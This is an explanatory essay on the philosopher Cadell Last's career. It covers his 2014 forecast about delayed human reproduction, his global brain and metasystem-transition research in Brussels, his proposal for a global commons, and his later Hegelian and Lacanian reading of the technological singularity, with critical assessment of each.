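# Cadell Last: from anthropology to the Global Brain Institute and Philosophy Portal

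## Anthropology training, science writing and the 2014 forecast about human reproduction

Cadell Last is a philosopher and writer who trained as an anthropologist in Canada. He finished a bachelor's degree in 2011 and a master's in 2013. In 2014 he published a forecast about the future of human reproduction that drew brief press attention. By that autumn he was a doctoral student at the Global Brain Institute in Brussels. His entry in a Belgian register of researchers (researchportal.be, *Cadell Last*) lists him from October 2014 at the Centre Leo Apostel, the interdisciplinary centre that includes the institute. He published the book *Global Brain Singularity* in 2020. According to his profile in an online library (organism.earth, *Cadell Last*), he has also done postdoctoral research in Vienna, lectured at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel and founded Philosophy Portal, a platform that teaches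 philosophical texts online.

Two ideas recur in much of this work. The global brain is the idea that people and machines linked by the internet increasingly work as one distributed intelligence for humanity. The technological singularity is a hypothetical future point when technology changes civilisation so fast or so deeply that what follows is hard to foresee.

### Chimpanzees, videos and blog posts

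Last has a BA in biological anthropology and history from McMaster University and an MSc in anthropology from the University of Toronto. The source for both degrees is *Cadell Last, MSc*, his advisory board biography from the Lifeboat Foundation, a nonprofit concerned with threats to human survival. The phrase "digital media junkie" suggests that he supplied the text himself, so the degrees are probably self-reported.

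He also did some conventional primatology. In 2013 he and a co-author published a study of where chimpanzees in southwest Cameroon build their sleeping nests, based on two four-week surveys in the summers of 2010 and 2011. At one site, where villages were growing and people regularly hunted the chimpanzees, every nest was in a tree. At the other, where they faced less threat, some slept on the ground. The study was small and careful, and very different from the paper that made the news a year later.

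While studying, Last also wrote for the public. He founded The Advanced Apes, a website about human evolution, and turned it into a series of animated videos with PBS Digital Studios, the web-video arm of the American public broadcaster. The Mary Sue's *PBS Digital Studios Releases First Episode of Latest Series The Advanced Apes* independently confirms the series and reports that the first episode was about human evolution, that new ones were due every other Monday, and that an earlier video discussed whether chimpanzees have culture. The Lifeboat biography lists *Humanity+ Magazine*, the Richard Dawkins Foundation and *Scientific American*'s *Guest Blog* among the places that published his writing. The *Guest Blog*'s editors invited contributions but noted that they did not necessarily share the views in them, so a byline there shows that they found a writer interesting, not that they agreed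 with him. Last described his subject as the meeting point of biological, cultural and technological evolution, which also fairly describes the 2014 paper.

### From lemurs to the end of reproduction

Last published the eight-page article *Human Evolution, Life History Theory, and the End of Biological Reproduction* in the journal *Current Aging Science* in 2014 and later reprinted it in his book. It starts from life history theory, the part of evolutionary biology that studies how organisms divide limited energy and time between growth, upkeep and reproduction. Energy that goes into building a bigger body or brain can't also go into offspring. An animal that breeds early may leave descendants before a predator gets it, while an animal that waits may become stronger or more skilled and raise its young better.

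Natural selection determines the timing of reproduction because fertility and mortality are the two components of an individual's fitness, a point basic to *Anthropological and Evolutionary Demography*. Biologists often write the expected number of offspring over a lifetime as R₀ = Σ l(x)·m(x), where l(x) is the chance of surviving to age x and m(x) is the average number of births at that age. Delaying reproduction sets m(x) to zero in the early years. In a population of stable size, selection favours the delay only if it raises later survival or later births enough to make up for the early births lost.

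Last then compares the living primates. Each group reproduces later and lives longer than the one before it, from prosimians (lemurs and their relatives) to monkeys, apes and humans. He counts these as three major transitions and connects them with encephalization, the growth of the brain relative to the body. He also points to culture in the transition from apes to humans. Our ancestors came to rely on learned knowledge to get food, and he argues that this created strong pressure to put more energy into growth before having children.

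Fossils provide decent evidence that brain size and culture are linked. Weber (2023) compared the cranial capacity of 193 hominin fossils from the last seven million years with the archaeological record of artefacts, and found that brain size and culture rose together from about two million years ago. The direction of causation is less settled. Hawkes (2023), in *Life history impacts on infancy and the evolution of human social cognition*, argues that longer lives and slower maturation can explain our bigger brains, since the length of development determines brain size in mammals. This matters for Last because, in his account of the human step, brains and learning delay reproduction, and his forecast depends on that effect continuing.

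Last next discusses the demographic transition, the fall from high birth and death rates to low ones that accompanies industrialisation. In the passages that appear in TheBlaze's *'Evolutionary Transition' Creating a New Type of Human, Scientist Says* (2014), he first attributes lower fertility to a longer childhood, then writes that it is probably more accurate to say that sexually mature people keep putting off having children. Parents also choose to spend their time and energy on the "quality" of offspring over the "quantity".

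He then proposes that a fourth transition has begun, "towards completely delayed biological reproduction" and a longer life. He says the only fundamental difference from the first three is that culture alone drives this one, which may be a sign of a deeper move away from biological evolution. He explained the mechanism more plainly in an interview for Business Insider's *Humans Could Be In The Middle Of A Huge Evolutionary Transition*. A person has a fixed amount of time and energy between birth and death and can spend it on biological reproduction or on cultural reproduction, by which he means creating ideas and passing them on. Cultural reproduction now competes with having children for that time and energy, and he said people are leaving the gene pool for an "idea pool".

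The claim about culture holds up well, at least for longer lives. According to Quartz's *A 72-year-old man now has the same chance of dying*, a report on research in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, only four of about 8,000 generations of modern humans have lived radically longer lives. Four generations is very little time for genes to change, so the gains must come almost entirely from how people live.

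The paper is a synthesis of other people's work. Its references include standard texts on life history theory, studies of primates and human childhood, research on falling birth rates and a table of fertility by country from the CIA's *World Factbook*. They also include the futurist Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* and the gerontologist Aubrey de Grey's writing on ending ageing. Last relies mainly on academic literature for the part about the past and on futurists for much of the part about the future. The closing chapter of *Human Evolutionary Demography* includes a call for energy budgets and formal mathematical models in this field. Energy is the central quantity in Last's argument, so an energy budget for modern adults would be the natural test of it, but his evidence for the modern period is mostly about the timing and number of births.

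### 120 years, no routine jobs

Last's argument reached general news sites in September 2014, and the coverage focused on the year 2050. In the passage that TheBlaze quoted, 2050 is when many experts expect the demographic transition to reach the whole world, provided industrialisation continues. That is a fairly ordinary claim about birth and death rates. Business Insider linked the year to a much bolder prediction, an average life expectancy of 120. So did Nolan, in *Anthropologist believes “cultural evolution” is on the horizon for human species*, an article for the University of Illinois student newspaper. Neither quoted Last directly on the figure, but he told Business Insider that he expected a transition to radical life extension "within 20 or 30 years", which if anything is sooner than 2050.

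By Business Insider's figures, life expectancy rose from about 45 at the start of the twentieth century to 80 in 2014, a gain of roughly four months per year. Going from 80 to 120 by 2050 would require a gain of more than thirteen months per year, over three times the earlier pace. De Grey calls such a rate "escape velocity", the point where life expectancy rises by more than a year every year, and Last's reference list includes his 2004 article on it. The gains so far have come from better health and later death, and nobody has yet slowed human ageing itself in any comparable way.

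Skepchick's *Is the “Natural Human Lifespan” Only 37??* quotes genomics researchers who gave 120 years as the listed maximum for the human species and 60.9 to 86.3 years as the range of actual averages. Last's forecast therefore requires the average person to live as long as the listed maximum. Afflictor's *The Biological Clock Isn’t Going To Be Around Forever* describes his ideas as sound but his maths as "far too aggressive", and that criticism of the maths seems about right.

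Last's second forecast, which he wrote to Nolan, was that robotics and artificial intelligence should completely eliminate routine jobs that need little skill or education within 20 years, and probably many less routine ones too. In the paper, this frees people to take up music, art, science or engineering as a vocation. He told Nolan that life could then look like an extended childhood, in which nobody has to worry about whether their activities have market value.

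The 20 years end in 2034. So far, AI systems have made some of their fastest progress in writing and programming, which usually take long schooling, while people still do most of the world's cleaning, cooking and caring. This is a problem for Last's argument even if the jobs do eventually disappear, because he expected machines to take the dull work and leave people the creative work. People who lose their jobs would also need another source of income to be free to make art. Rachel Anderson, a student Nolan interviewed at the time, said that jobs were already getting scarcer for graduates and that she did not think people would end up with more time for things they enjoy.

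Charles Roseman, a professor of evolutionary genetics in the Illinois anthropology department, called the theory "a very old argument" presented in a new way. He compared it to popular culture in the 1940s and 1950s, which promised a life of leisure with flying cars and robots to clean the house. He said that stories in which everything gets better leave out how much variation and extinction there is in evolution. He also said the theory applies only to an economic elite, because many people in the world do not get more complexity or a longer, better life. Nolan's article contains no reply from Last.

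The complaint about progress has some merit. Living lemurs are cousins of monkeys, not their ancestors, and have been evolving for as long as we have, so the sequence from prosimians to monkeys, apes and humans is not a line of descent. Comparing these groups can show that larger brains and slower lives tend to go together, but not that primates as a group are heading anywhere. The elite complaint seems only half right. It fits radical life extension and careers in the arts, but falling birth rates aren't confined to an elite. By Last's count from the CIA table, more than half of the countries with data were already below 2.1 births per woman, the level at which a population replaces itself.

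### Later, fewer, none?

Suppose we grant Last the trend. Does it lead to zero?

One problem is that "later" did not mean "fewer" in the transition from great apes to humans, the final step in Last's sequence and the one he cares most about. Humans mature more slowly than the great apes and live longer, but once they start reproducing, they have babies closer together. According to *Life History*, the Aché, a foraging people of Paraguay, average 3.2 years between births, against 6.6 for chimpanzees. At age 15 an Aché can expect another 43 years of life and a chimpanzee another 15. Robson (2011), in *Human life histories in an evolutionary and comparative context*, also found that humans live slower lives but wean earlier and reproduce faster than expected, and attributed the faster reproduction to cooperation.

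Culture seems to be part of the reason. *Humans are not cooperative breeders but practice bicultural reproduction* (2014) estimates that shared childcare lowers individual women's lifetime reproductive effort by 14 to 29 per cent compared with what other mammals would lead us to expect. On this view, culture reduces the energy a woman needs to have children, whereas Last thinks culture competes with children for that energy. Both could be true at different times, and the competition is easy to see in a modern city. If so, industrial society has reversed an older pattern, and Last can't present it as the next stage of that pattern.

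Human longevity also increased unevenly. Scientific American's *Why Humans Live So Long* describes how the anthropologists Rachel Caspari and Sang-Hee Lee used tooth wear to estimate the ages of 768 individuals from four ancestral groups. The ratio of adults aged about 30 to those aged about 15 was 0.12 among australopithecines and 2.08 among *Homo sapiens* in Europe between 44,000 and 10,000 years ago. Brains had been growing for well over a million years before that jump. In *Will humans start living to 150 soon?*, Hawks links the change to new ways of hunting and gathering that made food more reliable, with some contribution from biological evolution. This supports Last's belief that culture can lengthen lives, but Hawks also notes that populations grew at the same time.

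In the theory's formula for lifetime offspring, delaying reproduction is an advantage only if it leads to more descendants. If m(x) is zero at every age, R₀ is zero however long the life. Natural selection can therefore favour waiting until 20 or 30, but not forever. Last would presumably agree, since he says that culture alone drives the fourth transition. But this makes it a different kind of event from the other three, so they lose most of their value as evidence for it. His own correction about fertility supports this distinction, because the earlier transitions changed the age at which bodies mature, whereas modern people mature and then decide to wait.

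Recent birth rates are not enough to support the forecast either. A country with 1.5 births per woman has too few births to replace its population, but most of its women may still be mothers. Birth rates are also averages, so they don't show the variation Roseman discussed. If some families or communities keep having three or four children while others have none, and the children from these larger families tend to do the same, they will make up more of each later generation however the majority spends its time.

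The remaining argument for Last's conclusion depends on life extension. If people still die at 85, a society that stops having children dies out within a lifetime, and its ideas are lost along with its genes. Living to 120 would only delay this. For reproduction to end without humanity ending too, death from old age would more or less have to end first. On that point, the paper relies on de Grey and Kurzweil and has very little evidence from primates.

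## Doctoral research at the Global Brain Institute in Brussels

Last's paper on reproduction was about how individuals spend their time and energy. At the Global Brain Institute (GBI), he studied human society as a whole and asked whether it is about to organise itself at a level above the nation-state. The GBI is part of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, and many of Last's tools came from Francis Heylighen, the institute's first director.

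### Heylighen and the institute

Heylighen works in cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines, organisms and societies. He wants to know how parts that nobody directs form an organised, intelligent whole. In his view, humanity is undergoing a metasystem transition towards a global brain. A metasystem transition is an evolutionary step in which separate systems come under a new, higher level of shared control, as when single cells joined to form the first animals. The term comes from Valentin Turchin, who founded a long-running cybernetics project that Heylighen helped to edit.

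Heylighen was working on the global brain long before the institute existed. In 1996 he and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel founded the Global Brain Group, which mainly ran a mailing list. In *The Global Brain FAQ*, which he wrote for the Principia Cybernetica Web in 2000, he stresses that nobody is in charge of the global brain and that its thinking is spread over all the people and machines in it.

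Three Brussels organisations appear in Last's biography. The interdisciplinary Centre Leo Apostel (CLEA) dates from 1995, according to CLEA's *Latest events*. The Evolution, Complexity and Cognition group (ECCO) is Heylighen's research group within CLEA. The GBI opened in 2012, according to *Wiring the global brain* (PESA Agora, 2019), an editorial by the philosopher of education Michael Peters. CLEA created it within its own framework after a "substantial donation" from the Yuri Milner Foundation. Heylighen directed both ECCO and the GBI, so the difference between them was probably small for a doctoral student.

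According to Peters, the institute's aims include developing a theory of the global brain, building a mathematical model and simulation of it, and researching its effects on areas such as education, democracy and peace. Last worked mostly on the theory.

Sources differ on when Last began his doctoral research. In 2014 a conference profile at the American Society for Cybernetics described him as a PhD student at the GBI who was also writing a book called *Pathway to the Global Brain*. The Belgian register, researchportal.be, lists him at CLEA from 15 October 2014, but in the university's doctoral programme only from 7 September 2015 to 18 September 2016 and from 13 October 2016 to 5 April 2019. The likeliest explanation is that he began working with the group before the university enrolled him. Business and Management INK's *What is the “Global Brain”?* (2014) announced his first article on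 the subject in June 2014 and mentioned his campaign on Microryza, a crowdfunding site for research. An author's note at Sociostudies places his doctorate in ECCO, under Heylighen's supervision.

### How a network solves a problem

That first article was the eight-page *Global Brain and the Future of Human Society*, published in the journal *World Future Review* in 2014. Last calls the global brain "a leading hypothesis" about the current evolution of human society, which is generous, since fairly few researchers supported the idea. He then explains Heylighen's theory of challenge propagation and uses it to discuss the future of governance and religion.

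The theory treats people and devices as agents in a network whose links vary in strength. A challenge is a problem, question or opportunity that an agent can gain by addressing or lose by ignoring. Challenges travel along the links, and when an agent benefits from one, the link that brought it gets stronger. If a patient describes a strange symptom on a forum, and a nurse recognises part of it and sends the patient to a specialist, the next such question should reach the specialist sooner. Heylighen had earlier applied a similar rule to web pages, borrowing it from neuroscience, where the connection between two neurons strengthens when they are active in close succession.

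This is a plausible account of how a network gets better at finding answers. It is less helpful on governance, because people often disagree about which answer they want. A link can benefit the two people it connects and harm a third, and the rule would still strengthen it. Last's later articles deal with this problem more directly.

### Meat and language, coal and print

Last's main project in these years was to apply Turchin's idea of metasystem transitions to human history. In such a transition, subsystems come under a new control and together form a higher unit. Last thought that theorists had paid too little attention to the human case. In *Human Metasystem Transition (HMST) Theory* (2015), he identifies three such transitions since the genus *Homo* appeared and proposes a fourth. He argues that in each, people gained control of a new source of energy and could organise its use because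 they had a new medium for handling information.

| Form of organisation | Energy source | Information medium | People under one control | Time the transition took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bands and tribes | Hunted and cooked meat | Spoken language | 100 to 250, sometimes more | Hundreds of thousands of years or longer |
| Chiefdoms and kingdoms | Domesticated plants and animals | Writing | From 1,000 to as many as 100 million | Thousands of years |
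| Nation-states | Fossil fuels | Printing press | Up to 1.5 billion | Centuries |
| Possible global system | Solar and other renewables | Internet | 8 to 12 billion | Possibly this century |

Last bases his account of the hunters on diet and group size. By the estimates he uses, meat rose from about 5 per cent of the diet to about 65 per cent, and groups grew from a maximum of about 50 among great apes to at least twice that. Hunting on this scale required coordination and teaching, which both required language. Farming produced a surplus that somebody had to count and distribute, and the earliest written records are largely lists for administration and taxes. Printing spread the technical knowledge that people needed to exploit coal and oil, and fossil fuels in turn made it possible for more people to engage with printed knowledge.

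Last also sees a trend across all three, with each new system controlling a larger territory and taking less time to establish itself. He calls this the compression of space and time and expects it to continue.

The internet is the next medium in his sequence. He pairs it with solar power, along with wind, geothermal and perhaps nuclear energy. He counts nuclear fusion as "solar" because it copies what happens in stars. Renewables were much less developed than the internet when he wrote, but in his view this fits the pattern, because the medium has always come before the new energy source stabilised.

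The missing part is X, the new form of control. Last suggests it could be global regulation by a body like the United Nations, closer cooperation between states as in the European Union, stronger local government, or something new based on artificial and collective intelligence. He writes that he has his own speculations, but that here there are "more questions than answers". He still thinks the first half of this century could bring a fundamental disruption of the nation-state.

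### Three cases and a metaphor

Three past transitions are very few to base a prediction on, especially when the same person chose both the cases and the categories. Some of the pairings are weak. By Last's own dates, farming began about 11,000 years ago. Full writing came roughly 6,000 years later, so his claim that the medium comes first depends heavily on the word "stabilised". He gives the Inca Empire as an example of a vast agricultural state, but the Inca kept their records on knotted cords and had no writing in the usual sense. If knotted cords count, the rule is only that large states need records, which is true but has little bearing on the internet. East Asia had movable type by 1041, centuries before Gutenberg, yet England industrialised first. Last acknowledges that printing had far greater effects in Europe, but then something besides the medium must explain the difference.

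The forecast would also be hard to prove wrong. A world government would fit it, but his list of possibilities also includes a return to local government, which is close to the opposite of integration.

Last's best defence is that the human cases belong to a much longer series. He writes that biological transitions, such as the origin of multicellular life, have followed "very predictable patterns". But these cases support only the general claim that small units sometimes merge into larger ones. Nothing in the origin of animals corresponds to coal and the printing press. Heylighen is more modest in the FAQ, where he says that nobody knows the future of humanity, but that something like a global brain will probably evolve whether we want it or not, and that the only way to prepare is to reason from similar complex systems. That seems to justify the research without giving much reason to trust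 any particular forecast.

Others doubt that a society is anything like a brain or an organism. Heylighen (2007), in *The Global Superorganism*, concedes that sociologists have generally abandoned the comparison, partly because a society whose members are mere cells sounds totalitarian. He replies that biologists no longer think of organisms as rigid hierarchies. He also argues that global society, like a living system, produces its own parts, since people and their tools make more people and tools. But he admits that humans still compete with one another, and says society is more like a sponge or slime mould, whose cells can survive alone, than an ant colony. He concludes that the important question is how useful it is to model society as if it were an organism.

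It is fair to judge the model by its usefulness, and its record is mixed. In that article Heylighen predicted that the coming decades would bring a network that distributes goods automatically, an immune system for computers and worldwide agreement on values. Automated warehouses and security software at least partly match the first two predictions. The third, which depends most on people wanting the same things, has not come true. People have conflicts of interest over things like ownership and work, which a theory that starts from the brain can easily neglect because neurons have no such conflicts. Last's main addition to what he had learned from Heylighen concerned these conflicts.

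### Who owns the global brain?

Last began to move towards politics in another 2015 article, which he called the "information-energy metasystem model". A long extract appears in P2P Foundation's *Information-Energy Metasystem Model*. He borrows the idea of control information from the systems theorist Peter Corning, who defines it by the ratio I_C = A_U / A_i. A_U is the energy available to a system for its own purposes, and A_i is the energy it expends to control and use that supply. A village that uses 100 units of energy to make 300 available has a ratio of 3. A ratio that rose from hunters to farmers to industrial states would have been evidence for Last's theory, but he doesn't calculate one in his account of the three transitions.

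He uses the idea mainly to argue that more information does not by itself produce better organisation. Faster computers and wider internet access only make it possible, and people still have to decide how to use them. His example is the US National Security Agency, which used its greater capacity to spy on citizens in secret. Citizens could use the same kind of technology to monitor their government. In this version of the theory, nation-states are the subsystems, the internet is the medium for the new control, and the goal is a "global commons".

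He developed that goal in *Global Commons in the Global Brain* (2017), which appeared in a special issue on the global brain. Heylighen and Marta Lenartowicz, as directors of the GBI, edited the issue and introduced it with *The Global Brain as a model of the future information society* (2017). Last's article opens with a forecast that robots, machine learning and networked devices could disrupt work on a large scale and make inequality grow faster by about 2020 to 2025. AI improved enormously during that period, but the pandemic caused the biggest sudden loss of jobs, and most adults in industrial countries still depend on wages.

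Last's political argument, in the extract in the P2P Foundation's *Global Brain as Mechanism for the Global Commons*, starts from Heylighen's "guided self-organization", which means creating institutions that steer the global brain in promising directions but leave it free to try approaches nobody has foreseen. Heylighen had noted that the hard part is figuring out "what we want to do". Last answers that we should want a commons, where people share resources and manage them democratically. He rejects a global state because he thinks any attempt to close off the system from the centre would be futile. He also rejects reliance on the market, which in his view lets private interests destroy what everyone shares.

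He is careful to separate the commons from the commune of the Marxist tradition. A commune needs people to form new communities and, he thinks, to be less selfish than they are. A commons puts the emphasis on resources such as land, water, languages and ideas. He divides his proposal into two parts:

- An **automated commons** would use machines to run basic services such as farming, energy, transport and health care. Everyone would have access, nobody would own the machines privately, and human labour would disappear where people wanted it to.
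- A **collaborative commons** would let people exchange skills, knowledge and goods through online networks. They would post offers and requests, and reputation would do the work that money does now. Last draws here on Heylighen's own research on matching offers with demands.

In 2014, Last forecast that machines would take over routine work and leave people free to make art. He later accepted that automation by itself could enrich only the owners of the machines. Free access to food, shelter and health care would fill this gap in his forecast by giving people who lost their jobs something to live on.

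Last says he can't fully solve the problem of how to set this up. Some resources are scarce, somebody has to maintain the systems, and powerful interests oppose the idea. He recommends the work of Elinor Ostrom, the political scientist who studied how communities manage shared resources. Her work doesn't fit his proposal well, though, because many of her successful cases were local pastures, forests and irrigation systems with clear rules about who could use them. Last wants universal access on a planetary scale, which removes the boundary that helped those communities prevent overuse. His proposal works better for software and ideas, which one person can use without leaving less for others, than for water or electricity.

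The harder problem is who owns the internet's infrastructure, and Peters argues that global brain theory is incomplete without an account of this. According to the 2019 figures he cites, undersea cables carry 99 per cent of internet data traffic, and the number partly owned by Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Amazon had risen eightfold in five years. Peters discusses Heylighen's work but doesn't mention Last, who had already written that such companies should become commons institutions. Last expects this change to come from democratic discussion and a willingness to transform the international system, but the owners have little reason to agree to it, and he proposes no way to compel them.

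### Technological life

Last was also working on a far longer timescale. *Big Historical Foundations for Deep Future Speculations* (2017) is an 86-page paper in the journal *Foundations of Science*, first published in September 2015, before the commons article. It belongs to big history, the study of the past as one story from the origin of the universe to the present. Last (2019) explained the field's appeal with a phrase from the historian David Christian, who hoped for a "grand unified story" that could satisfy a human desire for a total view of reality.

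Last divides this story into physical, biological and cultural eras. He proposes that biological and cultural evolution together might give rise to technological life, and calls this possible birth atechnogenesis. The word echoes abiogenesis, the origin of life from non-living matter. P2P Foundation's *Atechnogenesis* defines it differently, as the passage from a world without technology to one with it, beginning with the genus *Homo*. The two definitions are compatible if early tools and language started a process that technological life would complete, but in his own abstract Last emphasizes a birth that has yet to happen.

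He presents the theory as an addition to, or reinterpretation of, the idea of the technological singularity. In the FAQ's version, taken from the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, an artificial intelligence that can build a more intelligent successor might trigger the singularity. Last places the change in a much older sequence, as the possible emergence of a new form of life comparable to the first cells.

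He then imagines two versions of an "Omega Civilization", the distant future of such life. In the first, expansion, civilisation spreads outward through space, which is the familiar picture. In the second, compression, it turns inward and does more and more with less space, time, energy and matter. The futurist John Smart, whom Last cites in the metasystem article, had already developed a similar idea. Compression would extend the trend that Last saw in human history, but there the word meant that people could travel and communicate over larger distances in less time. Faster ships and telephones helped them do that, but they are not evidence that a civilisation would physically shrink.

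Technological life also fits uneasily with Heylighen's picture of the global brain. In the FAQ, Heylighen calls the fear that machines will replace humanity groundless from a global brain perspective, because evolution builds on what already works and so our descendants will keep the human brain and improve it. This argument offers limited reassurance, since evolution has also driven most species to extinction. Last was less sure that biology and technology would remain complementary. In the metasystem article he calls biochemical and technocultural evolution "potentially" competing pathways, and cites his paper on the end of biological reproduction. If they do compete and technology displaces biology, it is unclear who would share the commons.

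## The thesis, the 2020 book and the turn to Hegel and psychoanalysis

Last collected most of these articles in his doctoral thesis, *Global Brain Singularity: Universal History, Future Evolution and Humanity's Dialectical Horizon*, and Springer published a book with the same title in 2020. His earlier work mostly described humanity from the outside, as a biologist describes an ant colony. He came to think that this left out the people doing the describing, and in the final part of the book he turned to the philosopher G. W. F. Hegel and the psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan for a way to include them.

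### From articles to book

Last had a version of the thesis ready by the autumn of 2018. He lectured on it that September, and organism.earth's page on *Global Brain Singularity* links to a copy stored in a website folder for November 2018, with "thesis articles" in its file name. Researchportal.be lists the thesis under 2019 but gives no date for the defence. His enrolment ended that April, so he probably defended it in the first few months of the year.

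Last's *Global Brain Singularity* (2020) is 324 pages long. It has an introduction, thirteen chapters in four parts, and a conclusion. Twelve of the chapters match earlier papers of his in title or subject.

| Part | Subjects of the chapters, in order | Likely earlier versions |
|---|---|---|
| I. Contextualizing Our Present | Big history as a basis for speculation; the "History of the Future" | The 2017 big history paper for the first chapter, nothing obvious for the second |
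| II. Challenges of a Global Metasystem | The transitions in human history; how societies control themselves; the global brain; the commons | Two articles from 2015, one from 2014 and one from 2017 |
| III. Signs of a New Evolution | Why people delay having children; the birth of technological life; its distant future | The 2014 paper on reproduction, and the big history paper for the other two |
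| IV. Field of 21st Century Knowledge | The division between subject and object; shared systems of symbols; dialectical thinking; the singularity seen dialectically | A 2018 working paper on the same division, and three articles from 2018 and 2019 |

The titles date the change in his thinking, since everything in the fourth part comes from 2018 or 2019. The titles alone can't show how much he revised the papers.

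Last defines "global brain singularity" in two slightly different ways. In the book's description, it is a future metasystem of civilisation with "a qualitatively higher coherence of order". *Lecture and Discussion with Cadell Last on Global Brain Singularity*, a report by the Bertalanffy Center for the Study of Systems Science in Vienna, describes it as the transition to this higher level of order, which technology and changes in people's minds and societies would bring about.

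Under either definition, the singularity involves people and machines together, not just Vinge's self-improving machine, and Last gave a 2020 book chapter the subtitle "Foundations of a Distributed Singularity". But neither definition includes a way to recognise a "qualitatively higher" order, so two people could look at the same society in 2060 and disagree about whether the singularity had happened.

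Five scholars endorsed the book for the publisher, and all but one had an obvious working connection to Last. Heylighen, who had supervised the thesis, called the book "an impressive piece of scholarship" and praised its review of the main singularity scenarios. Marta Lenartowicz was managing director of the Global Brain Institute from 2015 to 2018, according to CLEA's *Em M. Lenartowicz*. Clément Vidal is another philosopher from the same research centre, and Andrey Korotayev co-edited the volume that contains Last's 2020 chapter. The exception was Alexandre Pais, a mathematician and Lacan scholar.

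Independent assessments of Last's 2020 book are scarce. Harper (2020), in *Fresh Look at the Global History*, reviewed a different book, a volume that Korotayev co-edited, and mentioned Last's chapter in it twice without assessing its argument. That review is very little evidence of how outsiders received Last's own book.

### What an evolutionary account leaves out

Big history presents the universe as if the observer were standing outside it. In *Symbolic Orders and the Structure of Universal Internalization*, Last accepts that this has been useful but thinks it can't explain the evolution of the symbolic order, Lacan's term for the web of language, law and shared meaning in which people live. People describe this order from inside it and help to make it. Unlike a rock, which stays the same whatever geologists think about it, a nation exists partly because its members believe in it.

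*Cosmic Evolutionary Philosophy and a Dialectical Approach to Technological Singularity* (Last, 2018) applied this criticism to forecasts of the singularity. It appeared in the journal *Information* and was later reprinted in the collection *AI and the Singularity*. Last begins by criticising specialisation. Physics, biology and psychology have each explained a great deal by breaking things into parts, but Copernicus, Darwin and Freud also left humans with a smaller place in the universe. Last worries that the singularity could diminish humans' place again, this time through something we built ourselves.

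His first remedy is cosmic evolution, an account of big history as a growth in complexity. He measures complexity by distinctions (how many different parts a system has) and connections (how well the parts hold together). Stars made new chemical elements and galaxies held the stars together, so complexity rose on both measures. Cells, languages and cities continue this growth, so humans again have a place in the story.

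This still leaves out what people want. Humans act on dreams of things that don't exist yet, and a theory of only parts and connections can't explain how something absent changes behaviour. Last's example is Ray Kurzweil, the futurist he had relied on in 2014. He now describes Kurzweil's predictions of immortality as a response to the fear of death. He is less interested in whether they are true than in what they cause. They have helped draw people into building the next generation of artificial intelligence, and those people may bring about some of the future Kurzweil describes.

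I think this is the best idea in the article, if only because technology has a well-known example of it. Moore's law began as an observation about how quickly the number of components on a chip was growing. Chip makers then used it as a schedule for their research, so the trend continued partly because they expected it to. People who extrapolate such a trend without considering the effect of expectations leave out one of its causes.

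Last also compares the singularity with salvation in Judaism, Christianity and Islam. In both the singularity and these religions, the present world is full of suffering and death, and a future transformation puts this right. The comparison may explain why the singularity attracts people, but it isn't evidence against the forecast, since people sometimes hope for things that then happen.

### Hegel's contradictions and Lacan's Real

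Dialectics, in Hegel's sense, is thinking that follows how a position's own contradictions drive it to change. In his story of the master and the servant, the master's position fails because of its own contradictions. The master wants recognition as a free and superior being. He forces another person to serve him, but recognition from someone he regards as a tool is worth little to him. He also comes to depend on the servant's work, while the servant gains skill and a sense of independence by doing it.

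Last finds a contradiction of this kind between subject and object, that is, between a person who wants things and a world that resists. People try to overcome this division by finding something that holds everything together. In his rough history of Western thought, ancient societies found it in God, and modern science found it in the laws of nature. More recent critics, whom he calls deconstructionist, treat social power as the basic reality. He thinks each of them mistook something people had helped create for something that had always been there.

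His own proposal, "transmodern" metaphysics, starts from the division instead. In this view, people keep adding to the whole by trying to complete it, so there is no finished whole to discover. He therefore thinks the singularity can't be understood as a purely technical event, because its character would depend on what many different people were trying to achieve.

Last takes three terms from Lacan. The imaginary covers images and identifications, including a person's image of themselves. The symbolic is the order of language and rules. The Real is whatever resists both, and people notice it mainly when their accounts of the world fail. Last turns the three into steps in which people imagine something, act to bring it about, and arrive at a concrete result.

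This is easier to follow than Lacan, but it gives "real" two meanings. In Last's sequence, it is the result that people finally achieve. Later in the article, it is an absence that they keep returning to but never reach. A working quantum computer is real in the first sense, while the perfect unity someone hoped it would bring is real only in the second. The singularity may arrive one day if it is real in the first sense, but it can't if it is real in the second.

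Last tries out the method on theoretical physics. Some physicists hope that M-theory, a proposed theory of the basic constituents of matter, will unite gravity with quantum mechanics. He asks what would change for people if those physicists succeeded. Their success would probably change little about how anyone should live, and he is right that a "theory of everything" would leave many human questions open.

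He then goes much further and suggests that a deeper theory of quantum gravity would also have to explain conscious observers. Quantum gravity is about how gravity behaves at very small scales, and he gives no physical reason why a theory of it must involve consciousness. He also conjectures a loop in which physical laws produce observers, who eventually use advanced technology to produce physical laws. He supports this by arguing that a quantum computer could in principle simulate any physical process. But simulating a process doesn't make it physically happen, and the computer needs working physical laws before it can simulate any others.

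### Maps, villages and two famous men

In *A Reflective Note for Dialectical Thinkers* (2018), Last makes the more modest point that concepts are part of the world too. He distinguishes three views of a map: it matches the territory, it stands at a distance from it, or it is a territory in its own right. He favours the third view and calls its study "metaontology". A national border, for example, starts as a line on paper, and a century later people on either side speak differently and pay different taxes.

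In *A Reflective Note for Dialectical Thinkers*, Last presents dialectics as a way between deconstruction, which takes claims to truth apart, and metalanguage, which tries to describe everything from above. He also examines his own "internal territorial map" and reports finding a "quadratic twisted circularity" in it. It is hard to see how anyone else could check that. PhilArchive lists one citation of the paper, by Last himself in his next article for the same journal. Such indexes miss many citations, but the paper doesn't seem to have prompted much discussion.

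Last's next article, *Žižek and Peterson* (2019), is about the Slovenian philosopher Slavoj Žižek, who works with Hegel and Lacan, and the Canadian psychologist Jordan Peterson, who draws on Nietzsche and Carl Jung. Their admirers tended to see them as champions of the left and the right. Last argues that their disagreement is more useful if we first notice what they share. Both think Christianity still matters to secular people, both reject postmodernism, and both rely on psychoanalysis.

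The article also has his clearest example of the Real, which he takes from Žižek, who took it from the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss. Two groups in a village each drew a plan of it. One drew a unified arrangement of houses, and the other a village split in half. On Žižek's reading, the Real is the conflict that made each group see the village in its own way, not the actual position of the houses. Last thinks left and right differ in the same way, so nobody can describe the difference from a neutral position.

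There is some truth in this, since people who argue about a tax often disagree first about what problem it should solve. But an aerial photograph would still show where the houses stand. Žižek would no doubt reply, rightly, that it would miss the conflict, but it would also rule out some of the drawings.

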